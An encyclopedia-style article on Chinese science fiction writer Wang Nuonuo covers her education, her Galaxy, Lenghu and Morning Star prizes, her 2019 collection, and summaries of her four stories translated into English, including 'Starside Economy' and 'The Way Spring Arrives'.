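# Wang Nuonuo's career as a science fiction writer

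## Education, work in finance and the start of her writing

Wang Nuonuo (王诺诺) is a Chinese science fiction writer, born in the 1990s, who became known for her short stories in the late 2010s. Her best-known honour in China is the Galaxy Award for best new writer. English-language readers are most likely to know her from *The Way Spring Arrives*, a 2022 anthology of Chinese science fiction and fantasy by women and nonbinary writers, which takes its title from one of her stories. She has degrees in economics from universities in Canada and England. No source found so far documents a career in finance.

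Most of what is on record about Wang's life outside fiction comes from a single five-sentence author note in The World of Chinese, an English-language magazine about China that lists her as a contributing writer. The magazine ran the note in March 2021 beside her story *Starside Economy* (2021). Reactor, a science fiction site, published short biographies of everyone who worked on the anthology, and its note on Wang covers her prizes and story collection but not her education. The two notes plainly concern the same person, since both list her Galaxy newcomer prize.

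### Getting into print

*Science Fiction World* (科幻世界) is the obvious place for a new science fiction writer in China to send a story. The magazine began in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, in 1979. The Xinhua article *中国科幻的下一章* ("The Next Chapter of Chinese Science Fiction"; Lu, Yin and Xu, 2026) credits it with training a generation of writers. The magazine also first published Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, as a serial beginning in 2006. The novel later won a Hugo Award and made Chinese science fiction famous abroad.

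Writers didn't need an introduction to get into science fiction. In 1992 Wang Jinkang, an engineer who worked on oil rigs, made up a story for his ten-year-old son, who liked it enough to ask whether his father had read it somewhere. According to *the 3 generals of chinese sci fi* in The World of Chinese, Wang Jinkang wrote the story out in two days. He knew nothing about science fiction magazines, but he happened to find copies of *Science Fiction World* at a street vendor's and mailed in the manuscript. Twenty-two years later he won the Galaxy Award for best novel.

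*Science Fiction World* also had commercial reasons to want new writers. Science fiction had a short boom in China around 1980, but by the middle of the decade critics were arguing over what kind of literature it was, and a new policy required magazines to support themselves financially. *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究* (Lü and Fang, 2025), a study of how the magazine produced fiction between 1991 and 2006, describes how the editors ran it as a business, developed new authors systematically, and then moved into books, which brought commercial success. A beginner would publish short stories first, then a book if the stories did well.

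Some writers still take that route. Nian Yu, born in Shanghai in 1996 and another contributor to the anthology, published several stories in *Science Fiction World* and its young-adult edition, then a collection. Wang Nuonuo has followed roughly the same path, with a number of stories in the magazine and a collection in 2019.

Writers could get published by mailing in their work, but it was not easy. In *于科幻中生长* ("Growing Up in Science Fiction"), Regina Kanyu Wang (2025), not to be confused with Wang Nuonuo, recalls that her own style did not quite fit. Her first published story came out in *Mengya*, a literary magazine for young readers, while *Science Fiction World* was the main outlet for other science fiction writers. The two magazines had different tastes, and she tried to write for both, suited neither very well, and was often rejected.

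### The three awards

Wang Nuonuo's reputation in China rests largely on prizes, and the three that matter for her differ a good deal in age and purpose.

The Galaxy Award (银河奖, Yinhe) is the oldest. China Daily dates it to 1985 and Amazing Stories' *Report on the Award Ceremony of the 25th Galaxy Awards* to 1986, probably because one counts from the planning and the other from the first ceremony. The award began as a story contest that *Science Fiction World*, which then had another name, planned with a magazine called *Wisdom Tree*. Science periodicals across the country were in trouble at the time, and *Wisdom Tree* folded before anyone had received a prize, according to Science and Technology Daily (2024). *Science Fiction World* went ahead alone. Wu Yan, one of the first winners, had sent his story to *Wisdom Tree*. He later became the first person in China to teach science fiction at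 a university.

*Science Fiction World* still runs the Galaxy Award. For years only fiction published by the magazine or its book arm could win, but by 2014 the organisers had opened the award to all science fiction published in China. A Galaxy Award from the late 2010s therefore does not by itself show that the winner wrote for the magazine. The author note in *The World of Chinese* shows that Wang Nuonuo did, since it lists stories she published in the magazine.

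The newcomer prize is one of many categories, and the published results name a writer but no particular story. At the 2014 ceremony it was worth 10,000 yuan, the same as each prize for best short story and a tenth of the prize for best novel. That money came from Storycom, a company that later helped to organise *The Way Spring Arrives*. Locus' *2019 Galaxy and Morningstar Awards* (2019) lists Yang Wanqing as best newcomer. *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* (Li, 2026) reports that Hua Yanxin, another writer born in the 1990s, won the newcomer prize in September 2026, along with the prizes for best short story and best novelette.

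The Galaxy Award had no rivals for a long time. The Xingyun, or "Chinese Nebula", Award began in 2010, and several smaller prizes followed. Wang Nuonuo has won two of them.

The Morning Star Award (晨星奖), which Locus spells Morningstar, dates from 2015. The Science and Fantasy Growth Foundation, a non-profit set up to support science fiction writing, runs and funds it. The award described in Amazing Stories' *Report on the 1st Morning Star & Jinkang Award* is closer to an open contest than to a prize for the year's best published work. Anyone in the country could enter any number of pieces, in four length categories from flash fiction to novels. Judges chose the nominees, and readers' votes and the judges' marks together decided the winners. Wang Jinkang picked a further winner from the same nominees for the award named after him.

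More than 150 people entered that first year. They sent in 57 novels, 33 novellas, 57 short stories and 61 pieces of flash fiction, and the foundation gave out 250,000 yuan in all. The judges awarded no prize for best novel. The ceremony took place in Shenzhen on 12 December 2015. The foundation has stayed active. Its name appears beside a Shenzhen publisher's on one of the books in Locus' *2024 Xingyun Awards Finalists* (2024).

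The Lenghu Award (冷湖奖) is the oddest of the three because a town gives it partly to attract visitors. Lenghu ("Cold Lake") is in northwestern Qinghai province. Oil workers settled it in the 1950s and left when the wells ran dry. Because the surrounding land looks like Mars, the local government launched a "Town of Mars" project there in 2017, with a capsule camp and a menu modelled on what astronauts might eat. According to CGTN's *China's domestic sci-fi awards unveils winners in 'Town of Mars'* (2020), the township set up the award with Eight Light-Minute Culture, a science fiction company in Chengdu that hoped to build a business managing the rights to such stories.

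MagLoft, a publishing site, dates the award to 2018, which fits CGTN's report of a third round in July 2020. MagLoft also mentions a writing retreat in the town for established authors. Beginners enter the contest too. Yan Feng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in 2020 that most of that year's entrants were new faces. The award had run at least six rounds by the 2024 Xingyun shortlist, which includes a novella from a book of the sixth round's winning stories.

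If MagLoft's date is right, the Lenghu prizes that Reactor lists for Wang Nuonuo in 2018 come from the award's first year. They were a good result, but they are less prestigious than a Galaxy Award.

### Two degrees in economics

According to The World of Chinese, Wang has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of British Columbia, in Vancouver, and a master's degree in environmental economics from the University of Cambridge. The magazine does not say when she received them. No other source confirms or contradicts this account, but magazines usually get such details from the author, so a mistake is unlikely.

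Environmental economics deals with damage that market prices don't reflect. A paper mill that pollutes a river pays for its timber and workers but not for the fish that die downstream, so it produces more paper and more pollution than it would if it bore the loss. Economists in this field try to estimate the loss in money and compare ways of making the polluter bear it, such as a tax on each tonne of waste or a limited number of permits that firms can buy and sell.

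This branch of economics is useful in government, consulting and banking, so the degree does not indicate what she did next.

### The undocumented finance career

Neither biography of Wang Nuonuo names an employer, and no known author note, publisher's page or interview places her at a financial firm. The job title and dates of any work she did in finance are therefore unknown.

How much should one read into the silence? A second job would be nothing unusual. Chen Qiufan, one of the best-known Chinese science fiction writers of the generation before hers, worked for Google and then for the search company Baidu while he was publishing. Several of the biographies on Reactor mention an occupation outside fiction:

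- Gu Shi is a senior urban planner and has worked at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design since 2012.
- Nian Yu was working as a paralegal.
- BaiFanRuShuang is a chief executive and management consultant.
- Shen Yingying is a doctor of medicine.

Wang Nuonuo's entry in the same list describes her only as a science fiction writer. This is weak evidence that she wrote full time, because the entry also omits both of her degrees and could have omitted a job too. The note in The World of Chinese is slightly better evidence, because it covers her life outside fiction and mentions no job, but it is only five sentences long and may have left one out.

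The narrator of "Starside Economy" has lost a job at a finance company, but this is part of the plot, not evidence that Wang worked in finance. The only person in Reactor's list with a stated background in finance is Mel "etvolare" Lee, a translator with an MBA and an accountancy qualification.

Wang Nuonuo is most likely to be confused with Regina Kanyu Wang (王侃瑜), a writer with the same surname who entered Fudan University in 2008 to study business administration and later moved to a master's course in creative writing. The NYU Shanghai article *Award-Winning Author Regina Wang Probes the Future of China's Sci-Fi* describes her as a scholar at the University of Oslo and a five-time winner of the Chinese Nebula Award. She also worked as an editor on *The Way Spring Arrives*, so the two names appear together in searches. A story about a science fiction writer called Wang who gave up business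 for literature is probably about Regina Wang.

No interview has surfaced in which Wang Nuonuo talks about fitting her writing around a job, so any account of how she managed both would be speculation.

### Zhihu and the first stories

Before or while writing fiction, Wang gained a following on Zhihu (知乎), a large Chinese question-and-answer website where users often write long answers. The magazine The World of Chinese describes her as one of the site's most followed users, but does not say how many followers she had or what she wrote about.

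Wang may have turned to writing stories after her popular answers showed her that she could hold an audience, or her prizes may have brought in the followers. The note dates from 2021, several years after her first award, so without dated posts or a remark from Wang herself, it is impossible to tell which came first.

Her start as a writer is just as hard to date. The earliest milestone in either biography is the Galaxy newcomer prize, which one dates to 2017 and the other to 2018, so she was publishing fiction by then. She was born no earlier than 1990, which makes her twenty-eight at most when she won. Neither biography describes what she wrote before the prize or explains why she chose science fiction.

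Wang has said that one of her later stories began with "street-stall economics", which became a catchphrase in China in the first half of 2020. The phrase reminded her of the field outside her school, where people sold barbecue, snacks, comics and popular toys, and children crowded round the best stall with crumpled banknotes in their hands. She wrote that she began to understand what she had seen there only much later: "It is a story of equality—anyone can buy or sell." She then wondered what would happen if the stallholders and their goods came from different planets.

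## Publications and prizes in China

It is unclear which of Wang's stories was published first, or when. No source found so far lists the issues of *Science Fiction World* that carried her work. CSFDB (中文科幻数据库), a database of Chinese science fiction, is the most likely place to find a full list. Her first Galaxy Award, the best clue for now, suggests that she started in 2017.

### The Galaxy newcomer prize

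A short biography of Wang in The World of Chinese dates this prize to 2017, but one on Reactor dates it to 2018.

At first, Locus' award listings for 2017 and 2018 seem to show that The World of Chinese made a mistake. *2017 Galaxy Awards* lists Taiyi as the best new writer at that year's ceremony, held in Chengdu on 11 November. *2018 Galaxy Awards*, which covers the 29th awards, held in Shenzhen on 23 November 2018, has no entry for a new writer.

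But the Locus list is incomplete. It has only six winners: a foreign writer, two novelettes and three short stories. The same six appear in Xinhua's *Britain's Richard Morgan wins China's prestigious sci-fi award* (2018), which leaves out most of the other categories, and Locus refers readers to a Xinhua article for more information. The fuller list of winners for the 29th awards includes Wang Nuonuo as best newcomer, so she won in November 2018.

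The 2017 date is probably the year of the fiction, not of the ceremony. The Galaxy Awards honour fiction from an earlier year. The ceremony of November 2021 rewarded stories from 2020, the one in March 2023 stories from 2021, and the one in October 2023 stories from 2022. If the 2018 ceremony followed this pattern, it rewarded work from 2017, so both biographies are right and Wang had fiction in print by 2017. This is an inference, since neither biography explains its date.

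Locus reported in 2017 that public votes counted towards the prize but that the editors of *Science Fiction World* made the final decisions. If the same rules applied a year later, the editors who chose Wang as best newcomer may well have been buying her stories too, which makes the award a little less impressive as an outside judgement. However, those editors probably read more stories by beginners than anyone else in China.

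Bella Han, A Que and Wang Jinkang shared that year's short story prize. Wang Jinkang had by then been winning Galaxy Awards for 25 years.

### Two Lenghu prizes in the same year

Reactor also credits Wang with winning first and third prize in the 2018 Lenghu Award but doesn't name the stories. No other source found so far identifies them.

Wang may have come first and third in the same contest by placing in two different categories. By 2020 the award had separate prizes for different lengths of fiction, since CGTN reported that Li Mu had won the top award for medium-length work. If the first round did too, Wang's first prize would have been for the best story of its length, not the best entry overall. She could also have entered two stories in the same category.

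A book called *Twelve Lenhu Lakes* may contain Wang's two stories and so give their titles. File 770's *10th Xingyun Nebula Awards for Global Chinese Science Fiction* lists its cover as a finalist for best artwork at the Xingyun Awards of October 2019. "Lenhu" is presumably a misspelling of Lenghu. The organisers published the winning stories from a later round as a book, so this may be the equivalent for an early round, but that is a guess based on the title and date.

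The Xingyun judges, who were not the Galaxy's editors, chose five finalists for best new writer in 2019. Wang was not one of them, though she may no longer have counted as new by then. Yang Wanqing won, and less than a month later also won the Galaxy newcomer prize. Wang doesn't appear in the same list's other fiction categories either.

### The special Morning Star Award

Locus lists a special award for Wang's story "The Secret of Mountains and Names" in the 2019 Morning Star Awards, spelling her name "Wang Nono".

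This is certainly the same writer. Reactor's biography of Wang Nuonuo lists a special Morning Star Award for 2019, and Reactor gives the Chinese title of one of her stories as 山和名字的秘密, which the Locus title translates almost word for word. The English anthology calls the story "The Mountain and the Secret of Their Names". The award also shows that the story existed by 2019, more than two years before the translation came out.

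Locus does not explain what was special about the award. The other Morning Star winners on its page are translators, concept artists, an illustrator, film-makers and screenwriters. Wang's is the only prize there for prose fiction, although the award began as a contest for prose. Perhaps the organisers had dropped the prose categories by 2019 and wanted to honour one story anyway, or they may have announced the ordinary fiction prizes separately. Without that year's rules, it is hard to say how many other stories Wang's competed against.

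Still, this is the most informative of her early prizes, because it is the only one with a known story attached.

### One collection with two English titles

Wang published a short story collection in 2019, the year after her newcomer prize. Its title appears as *Silent Earth* in The World of Chinese and as *No Answers from Earth* in Reactor.

*No Answers from Earth* and *Silent Earth* are almost certainly the same book. Neither English title is official because the collection has not come out in English, so each outlet would have had to translate the Chinese title itself. That title is probably 地球无应答, which means something like "Earth does not respond". *No Answers from Earth* is close to that, and *Silent Earth* is a freer translation. Her Morning Star story also has two English titles, and in that case the Chinese shows that both refer to the same story.

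A catalogue entry or a copy of the book would settle the matter. It would also supply the publisher and the list of stories, which the biographies omit. Without the list, it is impossible to tell whether the collection includes her prize-winning stories.

### Three years in the annual anthology

According to Reactor, People's Literature Publishing House included Wang's stories in its anthology of the best Chinese science fiction three years in a row. Reactor does not give the years or the titles.

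Reactor published the biography in the autumn before *The Way Spring Arrives* came out in 2022, so the third of these anthologies had appeared by late 2021. If Wang's first stories date from about 2017, the three volumes probably cover years between 2017 and 2020.

Her three consecutive selections for an annual anthology may be better evidence of her standing than the newcomer prize, because a magazine has some interest in promoting the writers it publishes, while an anthology editor can choose from everyone's work. The selections also suggest that she kept producing good stories after her first success. However, the only source for them is one sentence in a contributor's biography.

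### "Turing Food Stall"

Wang's next known prizes came more than three years after the Morning Star Award. On 25 March 2023, the organisers of the 33rd Galaxy Awards announced the winners in Yingjing County, Sichuan. Xinhua's *China's oldest literary sci-fi award features younger winners* (2023) reports that Wang won the award for best adaptation potential with "Turing Food Stall".

The Chinese title is probably 图灵大排档. The first two characters are the usual Chinese spelling of Turing, and the other three mean a cheap open-air food stall. The story most likely dates from 2021, the year this round of the awards covered.

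Wang's "Turing Food Stall" won two Galaxy Awards that night. It shared the short story prize with four other stories, although Xinhua mentions A Que as the winner. It also shared the adaptation prize with a novella by Lu Ban and two web novels.

The short story prize is arguably her strongest result in China, because judges award it for the story itself. They give a newcomer prize partly for promise, and an adaptation prize for a story's film or television potential. The five-way tie makes the win somewhat less impressive, as only three stories had shared the prize in 2018. There is no sign that anyone has filmed "Turing Food Stall", which won the adaptation award.

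Both awards came in a year when the organisers were keen on young writers. Global Times' *Galaxy Awards encourage young sci-fi writers* (2023) describes youth as the main trend of the event, which gave out fifteen awards but none for best novel. Xinhua also emphasises youth, noting that Wang, A Que and Lu Ban were all born in the 1990s. This is the firmest evidence for Wang's age, as neither of her biographies gives a year of birth.

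The story's title suggests artificial intelligence because it refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed that a machine should count as thinking if people could not tell its conversation from a person's. The food stall suggests street trade, which Wang had already written about in "Starside Economy". No plot summary has turned up, so the story's premise and ending are unknown, and the title alone can't show what Wang thinks about AI. No interview or essay in which she discusses AI or algorithms has turned up either.

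### Since March 2023

No new book, story or public appearance by Wang dated after the 2023 ceremony has been found so far. She was not among the winners at the next Galaxy Awards, held that October.

She is also missing from The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026), although the same magazine had published her five years earlier. The omission is easy to overinterpret, because the seven writers all took part in an event in Beijing that March, in person or online, so the list partly reflects who was invited and available. Most of them are also older than Wang, and only one, Liang Ling, was born in the 1990s.

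Liang took up science fiction in 2018, the year Wang won the newcomer prize, and has also won a Lenghu Award. The World of Chinese lists two collections by Liang, from 2021 and 2025. Yang Wanqing, who followed Wang as the Galaxy's best newcomer, shared the short story prize in 2021. Yang then won a book award for a collection in March 2023 and shared the novella prize that October. By comparison, Wang has one known collection, from 2019, and one known prize-winning story since then.

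Patchy coverage may explain some of this difference. English-language reports on Chinese science fiction mostly follow prizes, translations and festivals, so a writer who published a story or two a year in magazines could easily go unnoticed. Her work could also be in anthologies. For example, Gu Shi edited *The Strange Girl*, a collection of science fiction by Chinese women that came out in January 2026, but *The World of Chinese* mentions no contributor except Gu.

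## The stories translated into English

Four of Wang's stories have come out in English. *The World of Chinese* published two in the spring of 2021, and *The Way Spring Arrives* included two more a year later. The magazine doesn't give the Chinese titles of the two it published.

| English title | Chinese title | Translator | First published in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starside Economy" | unknown | Zhang Yuqing | The World of Chinese, 7 March 2021 |
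| "Why Do Cats Gather at Night?" | unknown | Jesse Young | The World of Chinese, 27 April 2021 |
| "The Way Spring Arrives" | 春天来临的方式 | Rebecca F. Kuang | *The Way Spring Arrives*, March 2022 |
| "The Mountain and the Secret of Their Names" | 山和名字的秘密 | Rebecca F. Kuang | *The Way Spring Arrives*, March 2022 |

### "Starside Economy"

The narrator, an immigrant on Earth, has lost his job at a finance company and opened a street stall. In this future, Earth is a stopover where travellers restock. It is also a financial centre because it has a market in entropy. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless, and left to itself it only grows. For example, a hot cup of coffee warms the room slightly as it cools, but the room never reheats the coffee.

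Wang doesn't explain what people buy on this market. Usable energy would be the obvious answer, since everyone needs it and it is always running out, but the biggest buyers already own more fuel than they could ever use. The market is therefore probably more a joke about finance than an idea about physics. The astronomy is loose too. Earth is described as the oldest stop within 20 astronomical units, but one unit is only the distance from Earth to the sun, so the claim covers an area that doesn't reach Neptune.

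The stall sells protective film, the kind people stick on phone screens. The narrator applies it badly and leaves air bubbles. His real business is arranging deals between civilisations that each want something the others find strange. He compares this to French traders giving African chiefs a few guns for thirty slaves, which he says pleased both sides, but he doesn't mention what the slaves thought. The Milky Way Union's moral rules forbid many such deals, but as an unlicensed vendor he can always run away.

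Three customers come to the narrator with problems. Wang Wang, an old contact from finance, is from Planet Two, where people have given up families and gender to be equal. Now they want to give up their private memories too, but keep them in storage. Uploading them is easy, but somebody would have to remember the password, and that would be a private memory. If the narrator kept the password for them, somebody would still have to remember to ask him for it.

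Then an urban management officer turns up. In China these officers police street vendors, who generally dread them. This one comes from Luan, where adult males lose every organ except their genitals and turn into cones. Females lay eggs on the cones, and the young eat the cones. Males can escape this by leaving the planet before they mature. So many have left that there is now one male for every hundred females. The officer will ignore the narrator's illegal business if he can save Luan from extinction.

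The last customer is from Lin, where everyone lives off asteroids full of helium-3, a fuel for nuclear fusion. They are all so rich that nobody can live better than the neighbours, and this makes them miserable. Economists would say they lack a positional good, something people value because others have less of it. The customer wants an "audience" of poorer people, whom he also calls "vegetables", and talks about the joy of reaping them. The Chinese word is probably *jiucai*, garlic chives, which is slang for small investors whom richer players repeatedly fleece.

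None of the three can solve another's problem directly, so the narrator links them together:

1. Lin pays him a huge fee, and Luan supplies fertilised eggs, which can grow inside any creature if someone sews them onto a blood vessel.
2. He finds a cold planet whose people spend most of their time rooted in the soil, half asleep. They want to beat him to death for suggesting that they carry the young, until they hear the price. He has already taken 30 per cent of it.
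3. Some of the children go back to Luan to rebuild its population.
4. The others store copies of Planet Two's memories in their brains. They have minds of their own, so they will know when someone needs a memory and bring it back. Nobody has to remember a password.
5. These same children live on Lin, at the bottom of society, where they help rich people match clothes and arrange jewellery.

Every customer gets what he asked for, and the narrator makes a fortune. At the start he risked his livelihood and a beating, but other people bear the risks of the finished deal. On Luan, the young consume the male's whole body. Wang doesn't say what happens to the surrogates, but the narrator picks them from a group with the most body fat, which suggests the young may feed on them too. The surrogates agree to the work and are paid for it, while the children never have a choice. The children live fairly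 comfortably, but they carry strangers' memories and serve people who keep them around to feel superior.

Wang calls the arrangement a "triangular trade", the usual name for the Atlantic slave trade between Europe, Africa and the Americas. The reference is almost certainly deliberate, since the narrator has already made a remark about French guns. The narrator later has a motto: "Selling protective films is a means. Human beings are the ends." It echoes the philosopher Immanuel Kant's rule never to treat people merely as a means, which is how the narrator has treated the children.

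The narration switches from first to third person just as he closes the deal, and the rest reads like a legend about a great businessman. In the last line we learn that the finance company fired him for spilling his boss's coffee.

The story may be a response to China's 2020 campaign for street stalls, since Wang's own note links it to that year's catchphrase. That spring, Premier Li Keqiang praised street vending as a source of jobs after the first pandemic lockdowns, and some cities relaxed their rules. In one scene, officers raid the street, and the man at the barbecue stall produces a greasy document and points out that the new policy encourages vending. He also hands over some grilled enoki mushrooms, and the officer softens.

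The story responds to the campaign without being propaganda for it. Its vendors still need a bribe or a favour to stay in business, even though the policy has changed. Wang's note describes street stalls much more warmly, as a place where anyone can buy or sell, though in her plot some people may themselves be for sale.

### "Why Do Cats Gather at Night?"

Seven weeks later the magazine published a shorter and sillier story that also involves entropy. In *Why do cats gather at night?* (Wang, 2021), the narrator follows a pet cat, Ami, to one of the local cats' supposedly silent meetings on the grass. There Sonia Yev, a cat who is always pregnant, announces that it is Ami's turn to enter a small black box.

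The box comes from a 1935 thought experiment by the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger. A cat is sealed inside with a radioactive atom, and if the atom decays, it triggers a poison. Quantum theory treats the unobserved atom as both decayed and not decayed, which seems to make the cat both dead and alive. Schrödinger thought this was absurd. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed a theory in which both outcomes happen. On the usual reading, the universe splits, with a live cat in one branch and a dead cat in the other.

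Wang's cats split the universe on purpose. They know that its usable energy will eventually run out, which physicists call heat death, and they believe that each split slows this down a little. Wang invented this effect. In Everett's theory each branch keeps running down, and none of the cats explains why a split would help. Even Ami admits that splitting does very little.

Mike, a young cat at his first meeting, calls the box a cat-killing device. A week earlier, he saw his friend Jiangbao dead in it. Sonia Yev tells him that Jiangbao is alive in the other universe, where he and Mike are still together. But the universes can never meet again, so this doesn't help the Mike who saw the body.

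Ami is about to climb into the box when the narrator rushes out of hiding to stop her. Ami explains that cats can laze about and bully their owners with a clear conscience because they have a mission. She apologises for her past behaviour, puts a paw on the narrator's ankle and climbs in. The narrator can't bear to watch, so we never learn what the cats find when they open the box. But for years, badly behaved cats remind the narrator of Ami, which suggests that she died, at least in this universe.

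Wang got the idea from friends whose cats disappeared for a night every week or two, "like workers clocking in". In Jesse Young's translation, the cats say "until meow" and call their gathering a "meow-ting". Some of these puns must be Young's own, because they only work in English.

### The anthology

The idea for *The Way Spring Arrives* dates from the spring of 2019, when Regina Kanyu Wang and Emily Xueni Jin were visiting New York and talked to Lindsey Hall and Ruoxi Chen, the editors who later bought the book for the American publisher Tordotcom. All four liked the idea of an anthology written, edited and translated only by women and nonbinary people.

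Regina Wang explained the selection to Maxwell in *Interview With an Author*. She asked writers for stories, and Yu Chen, a Shanghai editor with long experience of science fiction, read them first. The American editors then commented on the ones both women liked. After several rounds, they had a mix of old stories and new ones written for the book.

Regina Wang and Jin gave their reasons for the anthology in *Announcing The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories* (2020). They argued that men had long dominated Chinese speculative fiction and that publishers abroad had generally overlooked everyone else. They also wanted to include fantasy and myth. The World of Chinese's *Turning the Page on a Male-Centric Sci-Fi World* reports that men aged 50 or over wrote 11 of the 17 contemporary Chinese novel-length works published in English in 2021.

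The English edition, published in March 2022, has seventeen stories and five essays. A Shanghai publisher issued a Chinese edition at the same time. In Reactor's table of contents, Wang Nuonuo and BaiFanRuShuang are the only authors with two stories each, so the editors evidently thought highly of Wang. They also named the book after one of Wang's stories.

Wang's translator, R. F. Kuang, was the best known in the anthology. Kuang had already written the *Poppy War* fantasy trilogy and had studied Chinese at Cambridge and Oxford. In the anthology's closing essay, she worries that a very faithful translation can make a story seem exotic, while a very accessible one can erase what is distinctive about it.

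### "The Way Spring Arrives"

The title story begins with a boy, Goumang, running through a village after Xiaoqing, an older girl who is leaving by boat. He wants to marry her. She takes him along on her errand, which is to make all the begonias in the world bloom by bringing spring.

In *The Way Spring Arrives* (Wang, 2023), gods and giant fish bring spring by moving hot water north. On an island in the South Sea, the god of fire and the god of rain boil the water in a pot the size of a village, which the goddess Nüwa left there after melting stones in it to mend the sky. The gods tip the pot into the ocean, about fifty giant fish surround the hot water, and Xiaoqing and Goumang ride north on the largest fish, Kun. Wherever they pass, rain falls and plants sprout.

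They stop at the western edge of the world to collect fallen meteors, which have people's wishes tied to them, and throw them back into the sky. One man has wished for his sick wife to get well. Goumang thinks this wish should count for more than a wish to get rich, but Xiaoqing calls it "a very small love". Goumang secretly wishes on every meteor he throws that he and Xiaoqing will stay together forever.

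The last job is to turn Earth's axis in the North Sea. The axis is a cluster of stone pillars attached to a gear that was once the heart of Pangu, the giant who separated heaven and earth. The gear has stuck every winter since the god Gonggong smashed his head into a mountain, so the fish drag the axis round with ropes. This tilts the whole ocean and raises an enormous wave, so Kun grows wings and flies straight into it.

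When Goumang wakes, the sun is up, and Kun and Xiaoqing have gone. In his pocket he finds a tiny red fish with Xiaoqing's eyes. His wish has come true, but not in the way he meant. He understands that he will now bring spring every year for eight thousand years and then spend another eight thousand as a fish, as she will, before he can become human.

Readers who know Chinese mythology have a clue to this ending from the first line, because Goumang is the traditional god of spring. Kun comes from the opening of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic in which a giant fish of that name turns into a bird. Wang probably got her numbers from the same chapter, which mentions a tree whose spring and autumn each last eight thousand years.

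The story is right that warm water floats and that warm currents carry heat and moisture towards the poles, but its explanation of the seasons is wrong. Earth's axis stays tilted at almost the same angle all year, and the seasons change because the planet moves round the sun, so that first one half and then the other leans towards it. Wang needs the axis to move because her subject is the work of bringing spring, which won't come unless somebody does it every year. Ami has a similar job in the cat story, but Goumang gets better results.

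Regina Wang told NYU Shanghai that the story makes readers rethink climate change and what a season is. She also praised it as a more playful alternative to mainstream science fiction. The second point is easier to accept, because nothing in the story resembles human-caused climate change. Only gods heat the ocean, and they do it as part of their job.

Reviewers mostly liked the mix of myth and science. The New York Journal of Books review *The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories* describes the stove, the meteors and the movable axis as echoes of ancient epic. One reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* compared the story to Margaret Cavendish's *The Blazing World*, an English fantasy from 1666, and enjoyed its grand tone. The story's main weakness, which nobody seems to have complained about, is that Xiaoqing spends much of the journey giving short science lectures while Goumang asks the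 questions.

### "The Mountain and the Secret of Their Names"

This account of Wang's other anthology story, which won the special Morning Star Award, relies on reviews.

Wreckage keeps falling on a mountain village near a rocket launch site. According to New York Journal of Books, the villagers depend on shamans to foresee the damage, and the shamans' names are a secret code that foretells disaster and rescue. A NetGalley reader adds that the magic comes from the villagers' ancestors through the mountain, and that it can change the path of the debris as well as predict it. The main character is a young man or boy who feels burdened by this inheritance. Gareth D Jones writes in SFcrowsnest's *The Way Spring Arrives And Other Stories* that the character and his grandfather try to cope with the future in different ways. None of the reviews reveals the ending.

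The danger in the story is real. Several of China's launch sites are far inland, so used boosters can fall on land, sometimes close to villages, whereas rockets launched from Florida drop theirs in the Atlantic. The villagers in the story therefore bear the risks of a space programme that mainly benefits other people. Wang studied this kind of problem in her environmental economics degree, although no source links the story to it.

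Jones found the story "touching and satisfying". The NetGalley reader praised its tension and the bond between the boy and his grandfather, and speculativeloaf, a reviewer on the book site StoryGraph, liked how it brings out the contradictions of village life.

### Criticism and later translations

Criticism of Wang's two anthology stories is hard to find, but not everyone singled them out for praise. The writer Marissa Lingen called *The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories* "a complete joy" and named four favourites, none of them by Wang. Jones preferred Nian Yu's story of an alien civilisation because it was the most purely science fictional, and said that many of the fantasies were not to his taste. The NetGalley reader who liked both of Wang's stories still called the anthology a mixed bag.

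The book scored 8.3 out of 10 on the Chinese review site Douban, but The World of Chinese reports that a few readers marked it down for having too little to do with women or feminism. Wang told the media platform Quanxianzai that "female" was the least important part of the label "female sci-fi writer". The same article describes her as an influencer on Zhihu before she started writing science fiction.

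Tor.com (now Reactor) published the full title story online on 1 March 2023 to mark the paperback edition. According to its publication note, the story first appeared in Wang's 2019 collection 地球无应答, published by Hunan Literature and Art Publishing House.

That was a reprint, and no new English translation of her work since 2022 has turned up. "Turing Food Stall", her double prize-winner of 2023, doesn't seem to exist in English. Regina Wang told Maxwell that she was working with partners abroad to publish the anthology, including both of Wang Nuonuo's stories, in more languages, but no such edition has turned up.
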